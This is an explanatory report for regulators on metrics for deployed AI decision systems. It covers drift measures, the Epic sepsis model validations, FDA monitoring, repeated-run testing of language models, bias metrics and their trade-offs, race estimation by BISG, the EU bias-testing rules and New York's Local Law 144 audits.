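Another problem is that acting on a prediction can make it look wrong, as when a hospital model warns that a patient is at high risk and doctors then treat the patient successfully. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes that this distortion grows as the model does more good. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* makes a similar point about effective interventions, and adds that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients and treatments change.

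A harmful model can also look accurate. Suppose it predicts poor survival for a group of patients, doctors treat them less aggressively, and they die. The deaths will appear to confirm the prediction, even though the model's use contributed to them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that models can harm patients in this way and still rank them well by risk after deployment. In some situations, a lower AUROC after deployment may be a good sign, because the model has led doctors to prevent the cases that were easiest to predict.

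Our lender made smaller loans to the borrowers it flagged, which probably prevented some defaults. Its model may therefore underestimate these borrowers' risk by more than the ratio of 2.0 suggests. Deployers should report what they did with flagged cases as well as the error rates, since a regulator cannot interpret the rates otherwise.

### Signals that arrive before the outcomes

Default usually means three missed payments within twelve months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). Our lender must therefore wait a year to find out how well its model worked, and it will make about 160,000 more decisions in that time. Lenders use early signals while they wait for the outcomes.

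One group of signals measures *drift*, a change after deployment in the people or data a system meets, or in how inputs relate to outcomes. The most common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides applicants into groups and compares the share in each group now (*P*) with the share when the developer built the model (*q*):

PSI = Σ (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P* / *q*)

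Suppose the lender groups its applicants by the length of their credit history:

| Credit history | Share at development | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 30% | 45% | 0.0608 |
| 2 to 10 years | 50% | 40% | 0.0223 |
| Over 10 years | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0975 |

Under a popular rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. By this rule, the lender's applicants have not changed substantially, although the share with short credit histories has grown by half.

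The cut-offs have little statistical basis. As du Pisanie and colleagues explain, the PSI that chance alone can produce depends on the number of applicants and the number of groups. A small lender with 100 applicants in ten equal groups would exceed 0.1 in about one report in three, even if its population never changed. With 40,000 applicants in three groups, chance would rarely push the PSI above 0.0002. Standard significance tests have the opposite weakness in large samples, where they flag trivial changes. In one of the paper's examples, a test concludes that the population has changed when the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%.

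The paper proposes a simpler measure called overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group. For our lender, the overlap is 30% + 40% + 15% = 85%, so 85% of the distribution is unchanged. A regulator could ask for this figure and the group shares, and require an explanation for large changes instead of setting a pass mark.

Drift measures can also rise when nobody's risk has changed. Suppose a model treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as risky. If a new company checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every applicant gains an enquiry and many will look riskier than they are. The PSI would rise, just as it would if the applicants had really changed.

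More seriously, drift measures can miss a real problem. If rents rise sharply, people with the same incomes and credit histories may default more often, but the PSI stays at zero because the model's inputs have not changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested several measures that do not need outcomes, and none detected this kind of change in either of the two domains it studied. The paper recommends periodic audits with known outcomes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that drift in a model's inputs correlates only weakly with losses in performance. Drift figures are useful for deciding when to investigate, but a regulator should not accept them as proof that a model works.

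Another early signal is the *override rate*, the share of a system's decisions that staff change. A fall from 4% to 1% may mean that the model has improved, that staff have stopped checking, or that a manager has started to demand a written reason for every override. The lender should report how many cases staff reviewed, how many decisions they changed in each direction, and eventually how the loans they approved against the model's recommendation turned out.

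Data on successful appeals can be just as ambiguous. Suppose 300 of the 16,000 refused applicants appeal and 90 succeed, which is 30% of appeals and about 0.6% of refusals. The lender then makes its appeal form harder to find, so only the 60 most determined applicants appeal, and 30 succeed. Although the model hasn't changed, the success rate has risen to 50%, which makes the model look worse, and the share of refusals reversed has fallen to about 0.2%, which makes it look better. Reporting the numbers of refusals, appeals and reversals would reveal the drop in appeals.

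Outages are easier to count, but a system can be available and still make bad decisions. Our lender's model kept running throughout the afternoon of the faulty data feed. An outage report should include periods when the system ran on faulty or missing data, how many decisions these affected, and what the deployer used instead. Deployers also need a plan for such periods. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US healthcare-safety nonprofit, has urged buyers of medical AI to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

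### How deployed systems compare with their providers' claims

Relying on the provider's own tests is risky, as Epic's original sepsis model shows. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, when hundreds of US hospitals had already installed the model, an independent study led by Andrew Wong found an AUROC of 0.63. The model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review.

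Later studies suggest that the problem was not limited to one hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients and calculated an AUROC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance. Tuttle and colleagues report that individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have predicted from the average how well the model would work on its own patients. The gap between claims and results is sometimes small, however. For Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, the same meta-analysis found an AUROC of 0.70, close to the 0.73 that Epic had reported, although three of the five studies behind that estimate had a significant risk of bias.

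Epic released its updated model in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 across their four health systems, so this time the results supported Epic's claim. The new model also performed better than the old one at every site.

But the AUROC omitted much of what hospital staff needed to know. At the University of Michigan, only 13% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Counting each prediction separately, Wong and colleagues found that staff at the four sites would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that developed within the next 12 hours. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases.

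The results may also be slightly too favourable because the study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which an alert may prompt a doctor to place. The share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals installed the new model, which suggests this effect was small.

Most of this evidence concerns one company's products, and sepsis is unusually hard to define and predict, so the evidence cannot show how often credit or hiring models fall short of their providers' claims. But it gives regulators good reason to require deployers to report local results at the threshold they use, alongside the provider's claimed figures.

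### The FDA's work on real-world performance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) which metrics people use to measure AI devices in clinical practice, how they define and weigh them, how they combine human review with automated monitoring, and what triggers a closer evaluation. The agency observed that companies mostly test AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as patients and clinical practice change. The request did not propose any required metrics, and the comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

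In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It covered monitoring methods including repeated benchmark tests, clinician reviews of sampled outputs, and checks for drift, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That trade makes sense only if someone is obliged to do the monitoring, and the FDA also asked how to divide this responsibility between manufacturers, hospitals and others. The agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

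The discussion paper is not binding. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which the agency first drafted in January 2025.

The FDA is also paying ECRI to monitor how AI devices perform in practice, under a contract announced in December 2026 (ECRI, 2026). ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of data for public dashboards, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). The dashboards will therefore probably not show a full year of results before 2028.

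Working with a group of hospitals is cheaper than requiring reports from all of them, and ECRI can make sure the group measures the same things. But hospitals that volunteer probably monitor their AI better than most, so their results may look better than a typical hospital's. The project also cannot identify a device that performs badly at a hospital that does not take part.

### Systems built on language models

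A lender might use a language model to read payslips or draft letters explaining loan refusals. Simple error rates do not suit such systems well, because a letter can be partly right and the model may give different answers to the same request. Regulators can therefore require deployers to grade a sample of outputs and run the same test cases several times.

Suppose the lender draws a random sample of 400 refusal letters and asks staff whether each one gives the real reason for the refusal. If 20 do not, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8%. That figure is only as reliable as the graders. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a study in which 28 graders of computing work used the same marking guide and still showed almost no agreement. In a set of British clinical examinations, the examiner's strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail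 results. The lender should have two people grade each letter independently, and should report how often they agree. Graders will probably agree more often on a factual yes-or-no question than on a general quality score.

Language models can grade far more outputs than people can. The FDA is paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to test a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations, according to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026). Until such methods have a good record, a deployer that uses an automated grader should also have people check a sample of the outputs the grader passes and fails.

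*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) supports requiring repeated runs. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, in 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers calculated the usual score, the chance that a single answer is right, and a much stricter one, the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each.

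The scores can differ greatly. If a model answers a question correctly in five runs out of six, its single-try score is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and only five of them contain only correct answers, so the chance that four runs chosen at random are all correct is 33%. The researchers multiplied the results for a family's four questions to get its strict score.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
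|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure, which requires every answer to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict measure.

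Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so these figures do not estimate how often a model would fail in ordinary work. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. But even low error rates add up in practice. If a model reads each document correctly 98% of the time, it will make at least one mistake in about 10% of five-document applications, assuming errors are independent. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers in the study, so a lender that relies on a model to read scanned payslips should test that task in particular.

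Tests should check whether a model's answers are correct as well as consistent. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and a test that only checked whether the answers matched would count these as perfectly reliable. The lender could assemble 200 past applications with verified answers, run each one six times, and add versions with irrelevant changes, such as a different layout. It should report how often the model is right on a single try and how often on every try, and repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model. The provider should not see the test cases, since it could then tune the model to pass them.

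### A short list of metrics

A regulator should choose metrics from this list based on how the deployer uses its system. The regulator may also want some of the error rates reported separately for different groups of people.

| Metric | When to require it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive and false-negative rates | The system flags or sorts people, and the outcome becomes known | Report both at the threshold in use, beside the provider's claims |
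| Precision | Staff respond to each alert | State how common the outcome is; do not rank deployers by it |
| Predicted and actual outcomes by score band | Someone uses the predicted probability | Wait for the full outcome period; explain how the deployer treated high-risk cases |
| Estimated outcomes for people refused | The system controls access to loans, jobs or services | State whether the estimate comes from random approvals, other organisations or expert review |
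| Shares of applicants in each group, with overlap or PSI | Outcomes take months to arrive | Use changes to prompt questions, with no fixed pass mark |
| Overrides and successful appeals | People can change the system's decisions | Include the number of cases reviewed, refusals and appeals |
| Outages and periods of faulty data | People depend on the system for timely decisions | Count the decisions affected and describe the fallback |
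| Graded samples and repeated runs | The system uses a language model | Use two independent graders and verified answers; repeat after every update |

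## Which bias metrics to require

Our lender received 40,000 applications, 30,000 from group A and 10,000 from group B. The groups could be two ethnic groups, or people without a disability and people with one. The lender approved 18,900 applicants from group A (63%) and 5,100 from group B (51%). The overall approval rate of 60% doesn't show this difference. A regulator can measure it in several ways, and a lender can look fair by one measure and unfair by another.

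### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The *impact ratio* compares how often each group succeeds:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Group B's ratio is 51% / 63% = 0.81. The *four-fifths rule* comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies issued in 1978. Under the rule, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) now considers the guidelines' reading of the law unconstitutional, but regulators elsewhere can still use the calculation.

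Our lender passes, though only just. It could refuse another 60 people in group B and still have a ratio of 0.80. But the gap between the groups is 12 percentage points, which is far too large to be chance. If both groups had the same chance of approval, the gap would have a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)) = √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/30,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.57 percentage points

where *p* is the overall approval rate and *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of applicants. Chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than two standard errors, and this one is about 21. At group A's rate, the lender would have approved 1,200 more people from group B in a single quarter.

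Now take a small employer that selects 30 of 50 applicants from one group and 9 of 20 from another.

| | Lender | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 63% and 51% | 60% and 45% |
| Impact ratio | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.44 to 1.28 |
| Gap in standard errors | 21 | 1.1 |
| Four-fifths rule | Passes | Fails |

The employer fails, although chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. If it had selected one more person from the smaller group, its ratio would have been 0.83 and it would have passed. An employer of this size that treated both groups identically would fail about a third of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early study, found that the rule can often lead to large errors in both directions.

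A regulator should therefore require the ratio, the counts behind it and a measure of uncertainty. The guidelines partly support this. Under them, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The counts also let regulators calculate the ratio for refusals, which can be very different from the ratio for approvals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the impact ratio is 0.94, which is close to parity, but the lender refuses people in the second group four times as often.

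Deployers should report the ratio for both the AI system's own decisions and the final outcome. Suppose an employer's screening tool passes 500 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 300 of 1,000 from another, a ratio of 0.60. Interviewers then hire 50 people from the first group and 48 from the second, so the final ratio is 0.96. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" approach, US agencies would not usually examine the tool. But the tool turned away 200 more people from the second group than from the first, and another employer's interviewers might not offset that gap.

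### Error rates and calibration within groups

The impact ratio doesn't take into account whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. An *error-rate gap* does, because it is the difference between groups in how often the system wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts people:

False-positive gap = false-positive rate of group B − false-positive rate of group A

False-negative gap = false-negative rate of group B − false-negative rate of group A

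Our lender's model flagged 2,400 of the 24,000 approved loans as high-risk, and the lender made those loans smaller. A year later, it can split the results by group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 18,900 | 5,100 |
| Defaulted | 882 (4.7%) | 414 (8.1%) |
| Flagged and defaulted | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged and repaid | 1,261 | 659 |
| False-positive rate | 7.0% | 14.1% |
| False-negative rate | 66% | 57% |
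| Precision | 19% | 21% |

A reliable borrower in group B was twice as likely as one in group A to get a smaller loan because of a mistaken flag. But flags were correct about equally often in both groups, so the lender could reply that a flag means the same thing for everyone. The lender sees repayment only for the loans it made (the selective labels problem), so to estimate the gap among refused applicants it would need random approvals or credit-bureau data for each group.

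*Calibration within groups* applies the same idea to the whole range of scores. People with the same score should default equally often, whichever group they belong to:

P(default | score *s*, group A) = P(default | score *s*, group B)

Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk of default for some applicants, and 10% of those in group A default but only 7% of those in group B. If the lender sets interest rates by the score, group B pays more interest than its risk justifies. Lenders can report this by splitting the table of predicted and actual defaults by group as well as by score band.

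Well-calibrated scores can still be unfair. A lender could ignore each applicant's income and score everyone by the average default rate in their neighbourhood. Its scores could be perfectly calibrated for both groups, but it would still refuse reliable applicants because they live in poor areas.

### Why a system cannot satisfy every measure

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally likely to be right for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct, and that one follows from the other when the groups reoffend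 at different rates. In the Florida data it studied, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years.

Her argument rests on a formula that connects four quantities: the base rate *p* (the share of people in a group who have the outcome), precision, the true-positive rate (another name for sensitivity) and the false-positive rate:

False-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true-positive rate

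If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true-positive rate, their false-positive rates must differ. For example, suppose a model screens 1,000 borrowers in each of two groups, with default rates of 10% and 20%. In both groups, it flags 60% of the defaulters, and half of the borrowers it flags default. It then wrongly flags 6.7% of the non-defaulters in the first group and 15% in the second.

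| | 10% base rate | 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Good borrowers flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Good borrowers in total | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

In both groups, the model makes one false alarm for each defaulter it catches. The group with more defaulters therefore has more false alarms and fewer good borrowers, so the model wrongly flags a larger share of its good borrowers.

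Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that 10% of people with a score of 10% have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

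The core of the proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who default and *y* the average score of people who repay, and suppose both are the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so

*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which gives *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*

Two groups with different values of *p* can both satisfy this equation only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Every defaulter would then score 100% and everyone else 0%.

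Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judgement too, so a lender would face the same limit if it replaced its model with loan officers.

### What this leaves for the regulator to choose

A rule that required equal precision, equal error rates and calibrated scores across groups would be impossible to obey in most real populations. Regulators can still require deployers to report all of these figures, but must decide which differences matter most for each use.

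If a regulator required equal false-positive rates in the example above, the lender could raise the threshold for the second group until it flagged only 53 good borrowers, but it might then catch 90 defaulters instead of 120. About 63% of its flags for that group would be correct, compared with 50% for the other group. A loan officer who knew this would have a reason to take a flag more seriously for a borrower in the second group. Separate thresholds may also break anti-discrimination law, because the lender would be treating people with the same score differently.

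As with overall error rates, regulators can reasonably choose bias metrics based on how a flag affects the person. The false-positive gap matters most when flagged people are refused a loan, and the false-negative gap when they are offered help. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores in the justice system are used to direct people to support, so a high score can be a benefit. Calibration should come first where the score is used to set a price. For hiring tools, the impact ratio may be the only figure available at first, since employers rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done.

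The regulator should also ask how the deployer measures the outcome, because the base rates may be biased. Arrest records, for example, depend partly on where the police patrol. A model can be perfectly calibrated to such records and still overstate how often one group commits crimes.

### When the lender does not know who belongs to which group

All of these metrics require data on group membership. Our lender knows its applicants' ages and usually their sex, but it may have no record of their ethnicity or disabilities.

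A lender can ask applicants for demographic information on a separate form that neither the model nor the loan officers see. This is the most direct method, and for disability it is probably the only practical one. But answers must be voluntary, and the people who decline may differ from the rest. Suppose 60% of applicants answer, and the lender approves 64% of them but only 54% of the others. An impact ratio based only on those who answered would leave out the group with the lower approval rate. Lenders should therefore report the response rate and the approval rate of people who did not answer.

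Another option is to infer ethnicity from names and addresses. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common a surname is in each group with the make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | group) × P(group | place)

Suppose 80% of a neighbourhood belongs to group A and 20% to group B, and a surname is six times as common in group B. The weights are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for group A and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for group B, so a resident with that surname has a 1.2 ÷ (0.8 + 1.2) = 60% chance of belonging to group B. US authorities use such estimates to enforce fair-lending law, and according to Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and a New York insurance circular also allow for their use.

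The estimates are often wrong about individuals. *STRATA* (2025) reports an overall error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters, and notes that BISG often misclassifies members of minorities in affluent areas as white. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) compares BISG estimates with the race that Florida voters reported. Assigning each voter to the most likely group overestimated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. Adding up the probabilities instead underestimated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

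Misclassification also makes groups look more alike than they are. Chasalow and colleagues show that, within an area, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two misclassification rates, if names do not affect the outcome directly. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, a ratio of 0.75. If 5% of the people it labels A belong to B, and 25% of those it labels B belong to A, the measured gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.5. The ratio rises to 0.82, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule when it should fail.

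Working with probabilities does not fully solve this problem. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that BISG's errors reduced the measured racial gap in small-business loan approvals by 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the underlying gaps as 1.4 percentage points when the researchers weighted applicants by BISG probabilities and 2.3 points when they inferred race from photographs. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that regulation based on self-reported race would increase lending to Black borrowers but also move lending towards richer areas.

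*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a better estimator, which assumes that surnames have no effect on the outcome once race, address and other recorded characteristics are taken into account. That assumption is plausible for a scoring model that isn't given names, but much riskier for a language model that processes the whole application, because the name itself may influence the result.

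Outside the United States, tables of surnames by ethnic group rarely exist. Chasalow and colleagues replace them with lists of typical names, which a language model can generate, and combine these with data on where each group lives. They got results comparable to standard BISG on US voter files and also tested the method on Lebanon's voter registry, where the groups are religious sects. A European regulator could try this, but it should first check the estimates against a sample of people who have reported their own ethnicity. It should also prescribe one method for every lender, so that lenders can't choose whichever method gives the smallest gap.

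A third party, such as a statistics office, could instead hold the sensitive data and match it to the lender's decisions. The lender would send application numbers and outcomes, and the office would return only totals for each group. This would keep ethnicity out of the lender's files, but applicants and lenders would both have to trust the office, and EU law makes some versions of this arrangement difficult. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) explores a related approach for LinkedIn's members.

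### The EU's wider permission to test for bias

EU privacy law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias. Since July 2026, the Digital Omnibus has extended this permission to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems. According to the preamble, deployers' actions can also cause bias. A lender might, for example, choose a cut-off score that affects one group much more than another.

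The new Article 4a permits this only when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The lender must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and strict access controls, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It should therefore save the totals for each group so it can compare one year with the next.

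Article 4a also forbids other parties to receive or access the data, so a lender that relies on it could not simply give its applicants' ethnicity data to an outside auditor. Having a statistics office use its own records might avoid this problem, but the office would need another legal basis. The text is unclear about whether a contractor working only on the lender's instructions counts as another party.

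The EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to limit this processing to what is strictly necessary and to define its scope clearly, the National Law Review reports. The final text keeps the strict-necessity test, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, still lists sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards. The privacy concern is reasonable, since a lender that collects ethnicity data to test for bias creates a file that someone could steal or misuse.

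The article does not require testing for bias. A lender that does not test avoids the cost, the privacy risk and the risk of producing evidence that applicants can use against it in court. Only a reporting requirement would remove this advantage, and the law imposing it would also have to state clearly which data lenders may use and who may receive them.

### Small and overlapping groups

Results for broad groups can hide large differences within them. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants each from older men, younger men, older women and younger women. It approves 70% of the older men and younger women, but only 50% of the younger men and older women. The approval rate is then 60% for men, women, older people and younger people, so the impact ratios for sex and age are both 1, while the ratio across the four combinations of sex and age is 0.71.

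However, a regulator cannot simply require results for every combination of characteristics. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and disability status make 60 subgroups. If the lender treated everyone identically and tested each subgroup at the usual 5% level, about three would still show a statistically significant difference by chance. With an approval rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a subgroup of 100 people and 5 points for a subgroup of 400.

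Small cells also threaten privacy. If a report reveals that the lender refused all three disabled applicants in one age band, anyone who knows one of them learns that person was refused. Leaving out that cell does not protect them if readers can calculate it by subtracting the other cells from the total.

One workable rule would require at least 100 applicants for a comparison and let lenders combine several quarters to reach that number. The regulator could receive results for smaller groups in confidence and publish only those for larger groups. It could also pool results from deployers that use the same model in similar ways. If numbers are small, the US guidelines already let investigators consider a longer period or the effect of the same procedure when others use it in similar circumstances.

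### Testing language models

Language models that read CVs or loan applications need an additional test, because their output can depend on a name or phrase that an ordinary scoring model would not receive as input. A deployer can submit the same application under different names and check whether the recommendation changes. Researchers have long tested human employers similarly by sending them matched job applications.

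Suppose our lender takes 1,000 past applications and runs each one twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The recommendation changes in 70 cases: the model approves only the group A version in 50 and only the group B version in 20. If the model favored neither group, each number would be around 35, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. If the lender follows the model's recommendations, group B loses a net 30 approvals per 1,000 applications, or about 300 a quarter among its 10,000 applicants.

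The lender should also run each application twice under the same name, because some recommendations will change anyway. If 40 of the 1,000 change in this control test, most of the original 70 changes probably reflect instability. Instability is a fault in itself, but it affects both groups, so the evidence of bias is the uneven split of those 70 changes.

Name-swapping can miss bias, because a model may treat names equally but still mark down applicants who attended certain schools or took a career break to raise children. Names suggest class and age as well as ethnicity, so deployers should use many names for each group. They should repeat the test after each update, as with other tests of language models, and report the results alongside the impact ratio for real applicants.

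### What a gap can prove

Critics of bias metrics argue that a gap between groups does not establish discrimination. Chouldechova herself calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Our lender's figures show why this objection has force. Suppose it splits its applicants by income:

| | Group A applicants | Approved | Group B applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 21,000 | 15,120 (72%) | 3,000 | 2,160 (72%) |
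| Lower income | 9,000 | 3,780 (42%) | 7,000 | 2,940 (42%) |
| Total | 30,000 | 18,900 (63%) | 10,000 | 5,100 (51%) |

Within each income band, the lender approves both groups at the same rate, so the whole gap of 21 standard errors comes from the difference in incomes. A regulator that fined the lender for its impact ratio would punish it for an inequality it did not create, and might push it to approve loans that people cannot repay.

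But the table does not prove that the lender's model is fair either. The regulator still has to check whether income predicts repayment well enough to justify its weight in the model, and whether another model would predict defaults equally well with a smaller gap. If the lender had split applicants by postcode instead, equal rates within each postcode could just mean that it was using postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity.

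The US guidelines use the ratio in roughly this way. An employer whose test has an adverse impact can defend it by showing that it is valid for the job, but should also look for equally valid alternatives that have less impact. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes the same point about AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She writes that under civil-rights law, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Inspectors can't answer that question from selection rates, but they can use the rates to decide which of several hundred employers to ask.

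A regulator should therefore treat a large gap as a reason to investigate rather than a violation. It could require an explanation whenever the gap is statistically clear and affects many people, even if the ratio is above 0.80. It also needs staff who can assess these explanations. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people who work in or around US fair lending, found that lenders vary widely in how they test for discrimination and look for fairer models, and that regulators' examinations have been the main force behind this work.

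## What compulsory bias disclosure has produced

Two American laws require deployers to disclose figures by demographic group. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated hiring tools, and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 covers mortgage lenders. By late 2024, researchers could find only 44 audit reports under the hiring law, and many reveal little about the employers that posted them. The mortgage law produces millions of records a year, which regulators and researchers have used for decades.

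### What New York requires

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law applies to jobs at an office in the city and to remote jobs attached to one.

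The auditor must calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for two sexes, seven ethnic groups and the 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity, 23 ratios in all. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can hide a large gap between groups among the top scorers. If a tool scores 500 people from each of two groups and 250 from each score above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 70 come from one group and 30 from the other, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

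Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 to keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's reading of the CV 60% is therefore not covered. Another employer using the same tool needs an audit if it gives the score 40%, the CV 30% and a writing test 30%. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets the test, and applicants cannot see the weights.

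Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers had complied. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any documents they had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

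The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have had no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs was out of scope. Of the 26 firms that answered the email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider cannot distinguish an employer that breaks the law from one that the law does not cover, so nobody can calculate a rate of non-compliance. Their sample also overrepresented firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

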